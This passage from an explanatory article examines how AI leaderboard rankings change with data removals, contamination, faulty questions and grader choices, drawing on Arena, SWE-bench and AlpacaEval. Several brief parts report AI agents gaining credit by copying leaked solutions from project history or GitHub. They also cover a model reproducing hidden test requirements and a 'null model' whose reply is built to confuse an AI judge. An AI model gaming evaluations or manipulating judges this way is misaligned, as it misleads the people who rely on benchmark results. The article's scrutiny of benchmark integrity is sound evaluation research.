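Arena's requests do change over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of contests against a rival to winning 80%, so the simulation shows how the distortion arises but doesn't measure its size on Arena. The reweighting that Arena introduced in July 2025 can't fully correct the distortion, because a retired model has no votes on the newer requests.

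Removals can also leave too few links between groups of models. Suppose models A and B have played only each other, and C and D have played only each other. Adding 100 points to both A and B would not change the predicted result of any contest they have played, so the votes can't show which pair is stronger. If B and C then play ten contests, those ten alone determine how the two pairs rank against each other. B and C are level if each wins five, but if B wins six, A and B both move up by 70 points relative to C and D.

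A Bradley-Terry fit has a single finite solution only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In a second simulation, the researchers ranked seven models of known strength from 2,000 contests. The fit recovered the right order when any two models could be matched, but misplaced the bottom four when each model could face only a few others. The researchers showed that removing many models makes a disconnected network more likely, but not that Arena's own network had become disconnected.

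### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the study's claims and defended its sampling. Most of the disagreements about facts have an answer.

- **Open models' share.** Arena put it at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models such as Llama to the published estimates gives 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree.
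- **The gain from private testing.** Arena objected to a claim of more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. That is a fair criticism. Their paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and 100 for ten in another, and even the lower figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers' formula gives 18 for identical variants, but it is an upper bound, and the exact calculation gives 14.
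- **Identical copies.** Arena pointed out that the two copies had overlapping intervals, so their scores were not meaningfully different. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A developer that can choose between two scores benefits from exactly this kind of chance variation.
- **The benefit of Arena data.** The researchers reported a relative gain of 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't show a gain of that size on Arena. Arena is right about that.
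- **An unstated policy.** Arena noted that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024) did describe how it tested them. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

The sixth claim, that Arena favoured large companies, is mostly a dispute about fairness. Arena said it let any developer submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta, for which the researchers had counted 43.

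A rule open to everyone can still mostly benefit companies that can afford to train dozens of variants. Whether that is unfair depends on what the leaderboard is for. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and the last column of the simulation supports this, since voters usually do prefer the chosen variant. But readers compare companies as well as models, and a company that chose from 27 candidates has an advantage over one that submitted a single model. The researchers therefore wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of variants.

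The two sides also disagree about sampling. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give its users, who vote for free, a better experience. The researchers wanted it to choose the matchups that would reduce uncertainty fastest. Both aims are legitimate, but only the second makes the ranking more accurate.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules that followed

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. This puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one it released.

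More votes would have measured the special version more precisely but would not have fixed this problem, because readers wanted to know about the version they could use.

On 27 May 2025, LMArena published a policy that dealt mainly with private testing. LMArena said that all developers could test several variants, and promised a public list of retired models from June. It would mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Meta's testing would probably have triggered this rule, but a developer testing ten variants would have avoided it and still gained most of the same benefit.

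On 18 September 2025, Arena replaced this with a broader "preliminary" tag. It applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one version. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the rule no longer specifies how many that is.

The tag warns readers about a possible selection effect but doesn't remove it. If Arena combines the old and new votes, a 13-point gain from 3,000 private votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 3 after 9,000. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the bias immediately but give a wider interval. The policy doesn't specify which method Arena uses.

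By 30 April 2026, Arena had also adopted a rule that addresses the Maverick problem. Arena can publish a model's score shortly before its general release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Other rules became less specific. In May 2025, LMArena sampled new models at five times the normal weight until they had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models at three times the normal weight. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the autumn 2026 version of the policy, describes sampling as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. It also allows Arena to list a model after 1,000 votes, whereas the earlier policy generally required 3,000. With 27 identical variants, the lower threshold alone would raise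 the expected gain from 13 points to 22.

### The vote window for Claude Fable 5

On 12 July 2026, Arena changed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards (Code, Vision, Document and Search) so that they counted only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had been on the Search leaderboard since 15 June and on the others since 10 June, so the change discarded at least two weeks of its votes.

Arena gave no reason in its changelog. Anthropic may have changed the model, or Arena may have changed how it ran the model. A technical problem on the four leaderboards seems somewhat more likely, because a change to the model would presumably have affected the Text leaderboard too, which the entry doesn't mention. But this is only a guess. Arena has explained similar decisions before and since. In August, for example, it replaced two image models' scores because it had switched from an outside host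 to the models' own servers.

The changelog doesn't report how far Fable 5 moved either. If votes had arrived at a steady rate since 10 June, the new window would have kept about a third of them and made the model's confidence intervals about 1.7 times as wide. Publishing the scores with and without the June votes would show whether the decision changed Fable 5's rank.

### How few votes can change first place

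Discarding far fewer votes can change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would do so. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two changed the top-ranked model, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

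Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and found pairs of models with close scores, one inside the top group and one outside it.
2. For each pair, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap, using a formula that avoids refitting the model every time.
3. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leading model ahead.
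4. They refitted the model without those votes and checked whether the order had changed.

Because of the last step, every reversal they report is real. The shortcut can miss some reversals, so even fewer votes might sometimes be enough.

They repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow several models to share first place. In that version, a change means a model joins or leaves the group in first place.

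| Leaderboard | Total votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
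| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, second-place GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to a model ranked 45th. Unlikely results like these affect a Bradley-Terry fit the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. Removing the two losses moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

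Huang and colleagues chose the most influential votes on purpose, so two careless voters wouldn't usually decide the ranking. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other leaderboards, the leader stayed first every time. The two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so the result is better evidence that their order meant little than that the votes were bad.

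MT-bench was the most stable of these leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, and rankings are harder to reverse when the scores are further apart. Basketball rankings were about as fragile as Arena's. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

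## What happens when contaminated or faulty questions are removed?

Removing faulty or contaminated questions can change every model's score without changing the ranking, or it can drastically reorder the models. The result depends on how evenly those questions had helped or hurt them. A faulty question has a wrong answer key, unclear instructions or tests that reject correct work. A contaminated question is in a model's training data, or the model can find its answer during the test.

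Maintainers' main remedies are deleting suspect questions, using only questions newer than the models' training data, writing a new test that resembles the old one, and flagging and removing suspect models.

### When a deletion changes the order

Suppose model A answers k more questions correctly than model B on the whole test, and m more on the questions that the maintainer deletes. After the deletion, A leads by k − m questions, so B overtakes A only if m is greater than k. Deleting a question that both models got right, or both got wrong, doesn't change their order.

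SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which AI agents fix real software bugs, has both contaminated and faulty questions. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed its public leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. The ten best entries had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51. Deleting those 336 tasks would keep the ten in order and triple the percentage gaps between them. But the top two entries were tied at 396 solved tasks, and each had solved 18 that the other failed, so deleting any one of those 36 would break the tie.

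Artificial Analysis selected the 40 hardest problems in CritPt v2 by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. When those attempts were scored without the removed problems, the seven models kept their order and the gaps between their scores grew by three quarters. A model outside that group could still gain on them, because any of the 30 problems it had missed would no longer count against it.

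### How filters go wrong

Developers usually look for contamination by searching training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching for eight-token sequences that also occur in a test question or answer. The software extends each match, gives rare phrases more weight and removes documents that overlap too much. It cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

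Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they look for traces of test questions in its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then continued the text. Some reproduced other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

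Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from memory 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Even this strict rule produced both false positives and false negatives. It flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as recited for each of the four models, but WinoGrande consists of nearly identical pairs of sentences, so a model can produce one from the other without having seen it. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with more tests, ERNIE's leak rate was only 6%. The reference solutions probably differ, so a model that had memorised HumanEval's problems and solutions would not reproduce those in HumanEval+.

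### Deleting questions or marking them wrong

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every recited question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1 → 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2 → 3 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3 → 1 |
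| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4 → 2 |

Five of the six pairs changed order. Hy3 and DeepSeek, the only pair that didn't, lost almost the same amount (1.3 and 1.5 points).

Deleting the recited questions instead would probably have left ERNIE in first place. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE failed to recite 14.6% of the questions, and its correct answers to those made up 14.2% of the whole test. It therefore got about 97% of the questions it didn't recite right, close to its original score of 98.6%. The same calculation gives 86% on GSM8K, compared with 91% originally, and 100% on the six HumanEval problems that it didn't recite. These three benchmarks account for about three quarters of ERNIE's loss if all 20 benchmarks have equal weights.

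ERNIE's true ability probably lies between the two methods' estimates. Marking recited questions wrong assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of them without training on them, which is implausible for school mathematics. Deleting them assumes that ERNIE had not trained on the questions it didn't recite, which is also doubtful when it had trained on most of the test. There is strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test questions, but not that it is the weakest of the four models.

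### Using only new questions

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training data ends. In 2024, LiveCodeBench, which collects dated problems from programming contests, used this fact to expose contamination. One DeepSeek coding model's score fell sharply on problems published from September 2023 onwards, while some other models' scores held steady. LiveBench set out to replace about a sixth of its questions each month. An update of that size changes ranks slowly, because a model that does 12 points worse than its rival on the new questions loses only 2 points to it overall.

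*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of new programming tasks from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Its benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects, and every model ran with the same simple agent software. GPT-4.1 was the only model whose score fell noticeably on the newer tasks, so it was the most likely to lose places in the ranking.

New tasks can introduce new faults. SWE-rebench uses an AI model to label the quality of its tasks because it has too many for people to check. The model was 67% accurate at labeling whether a task's tests are sound, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was 79% accurate at labeling whether a bug report is clear, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer.

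A date cut-off also treats older and newer models differently. Suppose model X's training data ends in December and model Y's in March, and a test has equal numbers of tasks from January to March and from April to June. The maintainer has three choices:

- Using all the tasks favours Y, which may have seen the first half.
- Using only the later tasks removes this advantage, but it halves the sample and widens the margins of error by about 40%.
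- Using every task newer than each model's own training data gives the two models different tests. If both would honestly solve 60% of the earlier tasks and 50% of the later ones, X scores 55% and Y scores 50%.

Each new model shortens the period from which questions are safe to use for all models. Older models may also do worse on recent tasks because they don't know the latest software libraries, which is a real weakness but not a sign of contamination.

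Question dates are less useful for detecting contamination when every question is old. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between the year of a SWE-bench Verified task and the share of the top ten entries that solved it. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the tasks have been public since 2023 and recent models could have seen all of them.

### Writing a parallel test

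A parallel test has new questions of the same type and difficulty as the original, so a model that has learned the skill should score about the same on both tests. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems modelled on GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost little. A model that lost 8 points would fall behind any rival that had trailed it by less than 8 points and whose score did not drop.

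More even falls can leave the order alone. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Both models may have learned the original tasks too well, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, but the ranking of these two models is the same either way.

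### Flagging a model

Kimi K3.1 Pro also raised suspicion on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges.

An AI judge found at least one such hidden rule in Kimi's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. If Kimi lost all credit for those nine tasks, its Terminal-Bench score would fall by up to 14 points. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, so Kimi's score on the index would fall by up to 1.4 points. Kimi's actual advantage is probably smaller, since it might have passed some of these tasks anyway and the judge may have made mistakes.

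A maintainer could take away that credit, attach a warning or remove the model. Removing the model moves every model below it up one place and, on a leaderboard that uses win rates, can also reorder the remaining models. FrontierCode 2.0, another test in the index, gives zero only to attempts that its software catches looking up the solution. This deters searching but can't detect when a model has memorized the solution.

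### SWE-bench and its human filter

SWE-bench began in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests from the original repair check its changes. Some of those tests check for details that aren't in the report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which an agent could pass only by matching the exact wording of a warning message.

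OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of SWE-bench's tasks. Three developers checked each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would discard about 27% of the sound tasks.

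GPT-4o's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of 500 tasks, was 33.2%, about double its 16% on the original SWE-bench. Its score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. Removing tasks that no model can solve raises all scores by the same proportion, so even a doubling doesn't have to change any ranks.

The filter also let many faulty tasks through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). The best models were then solving 80.9% of all tasks, so these faults could explain most of the remaining failures.

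These faults also increased the advantage a model could get from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later release of the software. Solving those 31 tasks adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, while only 8.8 points separated the top thirty entries in the analysis by Liu and colleagues.

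OpenAI then tried to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorised material. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Opinions of the old benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still differ. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark and uses 484 of the 500 tasks, but another Epoch AI review called the error rate relatively low. Both views are defensible, because faults in 16% of tasks matter little when the best model solves half the benchmark but a great deal when it solves 80%. Liu and colleagues cite an audit in which removing faulty tasks raised the average score by 9.9% and changed the rankings. Some of those changes may mean little, since Liu and colleagues' own tests could not reliably separate any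 two neighbouring entries in the top thirty.

### Answers in the project's history

In 2025, users found a different kind of leak in SWE-bench. The project copies given to agents still contained later code changes, including the fix the agent was supposed to write, so an agent could find the answer in the project's history. The SWE-bench team removed the later history, but the same problem then appeared in SWE-Bench Pro.

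Such leaks are common. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about two coding models, found that all four of its agent benchmarks let agents find solutions in the project history or on the web. The models' developers removed the history from the affected tasks before running their tests. This was the right decision, but it puts their models at a disadvantage against any rival tested on the unrepaired versions.

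Blocking a leak can reorder models because some use it far more than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) describes a frontier model that had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a drop of 114 tasks, or 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites on only 5% of tasks when it had network access, so blocking them could lower its score by at most 5 points.

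### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the AI-assisted review to select weak tests, which let incomplete work pass, as a task's main problem.

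Dan and colleagues published a repaired version in October. They changed 391 tasks, discarded 89 and kept the other 251 with only general improvements to the grading software. Their audits also produced false alarms. Engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. The most common false alarm was a complaint that the instructions gave away the solution.

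Many of the repairs probably helped the leading models equally. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every tested system had failed 18 before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. But one fault in the old grading software affected the models unequally. It rejected correct work if the agent had also updated a particular test file, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. A less thorough agent that left the file unchanged would not have been penalized.

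Dan and colleagues don't compare the same models on the old and new versions, so the overall effect on ranks is unknown. They report results for 11 systems on the 642 remaining tasks and on a "Hard" subset of 51. Of the 55 pairs of systems, 47 keep the same order on the subset, seven reverse and one ties. Five of the seven reversals depend on a difference of one to three tasks, so chance could easily explain them.

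The other two involve Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fell from seventh place to ninth. It had beaten Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the full set, but it solved 30 of the hard tasks while they solved 45 and 44. This difference is too large to dismiss, but the selection method may exaggerate it. A task entered the subset only if at least two of five model families had failed on it, and some of those failures would have been bad luck.

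### Wrong answers in exams

Hugging Face removed a whole test, DROP, from its first Open LLM Leaderboard in December 2023, about a month after adding it. DROP asks for calculations based on a short text, and the scoring software had misread many correct answers. It was one of seven equally weighted tests, so a model that led a rival by 14 points on it lost 2 points of average score relative to that rival.

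A maintainer can also correct individual questions. For MMLU-Redux, researchers rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the full benchmark contained errors. In virology, the figure was 57%. Correcting an answer can take credit from one model and give it to another, so correcting errors in 6.5% of questions can change the gap between two models by at most 13 percentage points. The change is usually much smaller because strong models tend to miss the same questions with wrong answer keys. In a subject with as many errors as virology, the models' order can change considerably.

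Test results can help identify bad questions. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for questions on which success has little or no relation to success on the rest of the test. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Maintainers can run this check only if they keep each model's result on every question, and outsiders can run it only if the maintainers publish those results.

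Humanity's Last Exam has gone through several rounds of cleaning. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* had 2,700 questions. Scale Labs then used AI search tools to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, removed them and replaced some, which left 2,500. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers. The exam's creators later worked with researchers in the relevant fields to produce HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

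Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the old and new exams are not comparable, and corrected answers are only one reason. Its version of the old exam had 2,158 questions, all text. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, and a model that can't process images must answer them from the text alone. If such a model solves half of the text questions and none of the image questions, it scores 36% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 50% on a text-only exam of the same difficulty. At the exam's 10% weight, that difference lowers the model's Intelligence Index score by 1.4 points, even if the old exam's answer key had contained no errors.

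## How much does the order depend on the grader?

A new grader can move models by hundreds of places, but it changes the order only if the old grader's mistakes lowered some models' scores more than others'. Small changes to the prompt and the harness can have the same effect, because they affect which answers reach the grader and in what form.

### Correct answers that the software couldn't read

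The second Open LLM Leaderboard tested mathematics with MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems. The prompt included five solved examples that ended with the same sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grading software looked for that sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each step:

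- **Finding the answer.** A model got no credit if it introduced a correct answer in its own words or put it in a box, as many mathematical texts do.
- **Converting it.** The software couldn't read intervals, matrices or percentages. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to a plain 0.
- **Comparing it.** The software treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and also "k = 1" and "1".

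Hugging Face replaced this software with a new parser, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The models gained an average of 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the gains were very uneven. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put answers in boxes, and Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled theirs. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics table, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the places just below them.

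On the overall leaderboard, the top four models stayed in place, while many others rose 200 places or more. Mathematics was one of six equally weighted tests, so a gain of 30 points on it added five points to a model's average. That was enough to pass many models in the crowded middle of the table.

Users had noticed the problem earlier. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked why the model's base and instruction-tuned versions had such different mathematics results. The maintainers replied that the tuned model didn't follow the format of the examples. That is a weakness if another program has to read the answers. But the leaderboard already tested instruction following separately, with IFEval, so the old parser penalised the same weakness a second time and counted it as poor mathematics.

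An earlier bug affected fewer models, making the GSM8K scores of about 150 much too low. Hugging Face explained the bug after Weyaxi asked, in *About GSM8K Scores*, why some models' results were rising. It reran the test on the affected models, which raised their scores relative to all the others.

### Three versions of the same exam

In 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, above Meta's larger LLaMA-65B. Users objected that LLaMA's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated by running the same models with three implementations of MMLU:

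- The original code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the model's most probable next token, so the model gets no credit if that token is not the correct letter.
- The Harness, a testing program from the research group EleutherAI, then compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
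|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

Of the three models, Falcon ranked first under the Harness and last under the other two implementations. Its MMLU score relative to LLaMA-65B's differed by 11.7 points between the Harness and the original code. MMLU was then one of four tests on the leaderboard, so the choice of code changed the gap between the two models' average scores by 2.9 points. EleutherAI later updated the Harness to match the original code.

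Different set-ups continued to produce different scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured 65.22% for Google's Gemini, while Google reported 71.8% in its own paper. Both tests gave the model five examples. CRFM blamed such gaps partly on developers that didn't publish their prompts or use open testing software.

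### Rewording questions and shuffling options

Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) made small changes to MMLU, such as shuffling the answer options or changing how the software selected the model's answer. Some models moved as many as eight places in the ranking.

Shuffling the answer options matters because some models favour certain positions when they are unsure. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks the first option on the remaining questions. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, and 74% if a reshuffle puts 35% of them first. A model that knows the same answers but guesses the rest at random scores 70% both times.

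Rewording the questions seems to affect ranks less. Lunardi and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the order stayed fairly stable. Unfamiliar wording probably makes a test harder for most models, whereas a new option order helps or hurts each model depending on which answer positions it tends to pick.

### What AI judges prefer

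Many leaderboards ask an AI model to judge open-ended answers. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented three biases in early judges when they introduced MT-bench:

- **Position.** They gave GPT-4 two answers written by the same model, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.
- **Length.** They padded answers by rewording a list and adding it to the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.
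- **Own answers.** GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. The researchers considered this too little data to prove a bias.

Newer judges may behave differently, but maintainers still need to check for these biases. Position bias is the easiest to correct because a maintainer can run each comparison in both orders.

Answer length requires a statistical correction because it can easily change the result. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard from Stanford researchers, has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. When Dubois and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

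Their correction predicts each verdict from the model's strength, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. In simplified form,

P(model beats baseline) = 1/(1+exp(-(s + c·tanh(d) + r)))

Here, s is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the standardised difference in length, c is the effect of length, and r is the adjustment for the request. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence has less effect than the one before. After fitting the formula, the software sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. As with Arena's style control, a model with shorter answers can then overtake one that won more often before the correction.

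With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed. Proprietary models with short answers rose, while open models trained on human preferences tended to lose the most places. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet correct for style, so its ranking still reflected human voters' preference for long answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge had favored long answers even more than the voters did.

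Arena-Hard, LMSYS's set of difficult requests, has also changed its official judge, from GPT-4 Turbo in the first version to Gemini 2.5 in version 2.0, released in April 2025. Version 2.0 also applied style control and replaced the requests and the baseline model, so comparing the two versions' rankings can't isolate the effect of the new judge. But version 2.0 offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge, and because both judges grade the same answers, comparing their rankings shows how much the choice of judge matters.

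Correcting for length doesn't stop deliberate manipulation. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that answered every request with the same irrelevant reply, which contained text designed to confuse the judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

### One judge or several?

Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three smaller models from different companies agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 alone did, at about a seventh of the cost. Artificial Analysis also uses several judges for its pairwise tests.

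A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each choose the better answer 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. A panel will therefore be biased toward long answers if all its judges are.

A panel also doesn't fully remove favouritism towards a judge's own model family. Suppose judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each add six points to the win rates of their own company's models. Averaging the win rates from the three judges gives each of those companies a two-point advantage over DeepSeek, which has no judge on the panel. A maintainer could exclude judges from contests involving their own company's models, but different models would then face different judges, some stricter than others.

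Maintainers usually defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could predict what these experts would prefer on these questions, but not that it judged better than they did. If 90% of people prefer answer A in every comparison, two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks A agrees with one of them 90% of the time.

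An overall agreement rate also doesn't reveal much about any particular pair of models. If people are evenly split between models A and B, a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time could give A anywhere from 35% to 65% of the wins. At 65%, A would lead by about 108 points on Arena's scale. To rule this out, a maintainer has to check whether the judge's disagreements with people favour particular models.

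For factual questions, a judge needs a source to check answers against. Human agreement can't establish that an answer is true, because people miss errors too.

### Vectara's new hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, ranks models by how often their summaries contain claims that the original document doesn't support. Its own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents that models summarize because the leading models' results had become too close together.

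The old test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and based its rates on the 831 that every model summarised. The new one uses more than 7,700 documents of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts. Its prompt tells models not to infer anything and limits a summary to 20% of the original's length. The grader changed too. Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* names HHEM-2.1 as the grader in August 2025, while DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* names HHEM-2.3 for the new version.

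| Model | Old rate, August 2025 | Old rank | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 13 | over 10%, effort not stated |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | 32 | over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 44 | 3.3%, the lowest |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 92 | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first even though its hallucination rate increased slightly, partly because other models' rates increased much more. It also rose because Vectara dropped models that were no longer widely used and limited its new top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of requests. These exclusions don't explain why Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b switched order, since Vectara tested both models each time.

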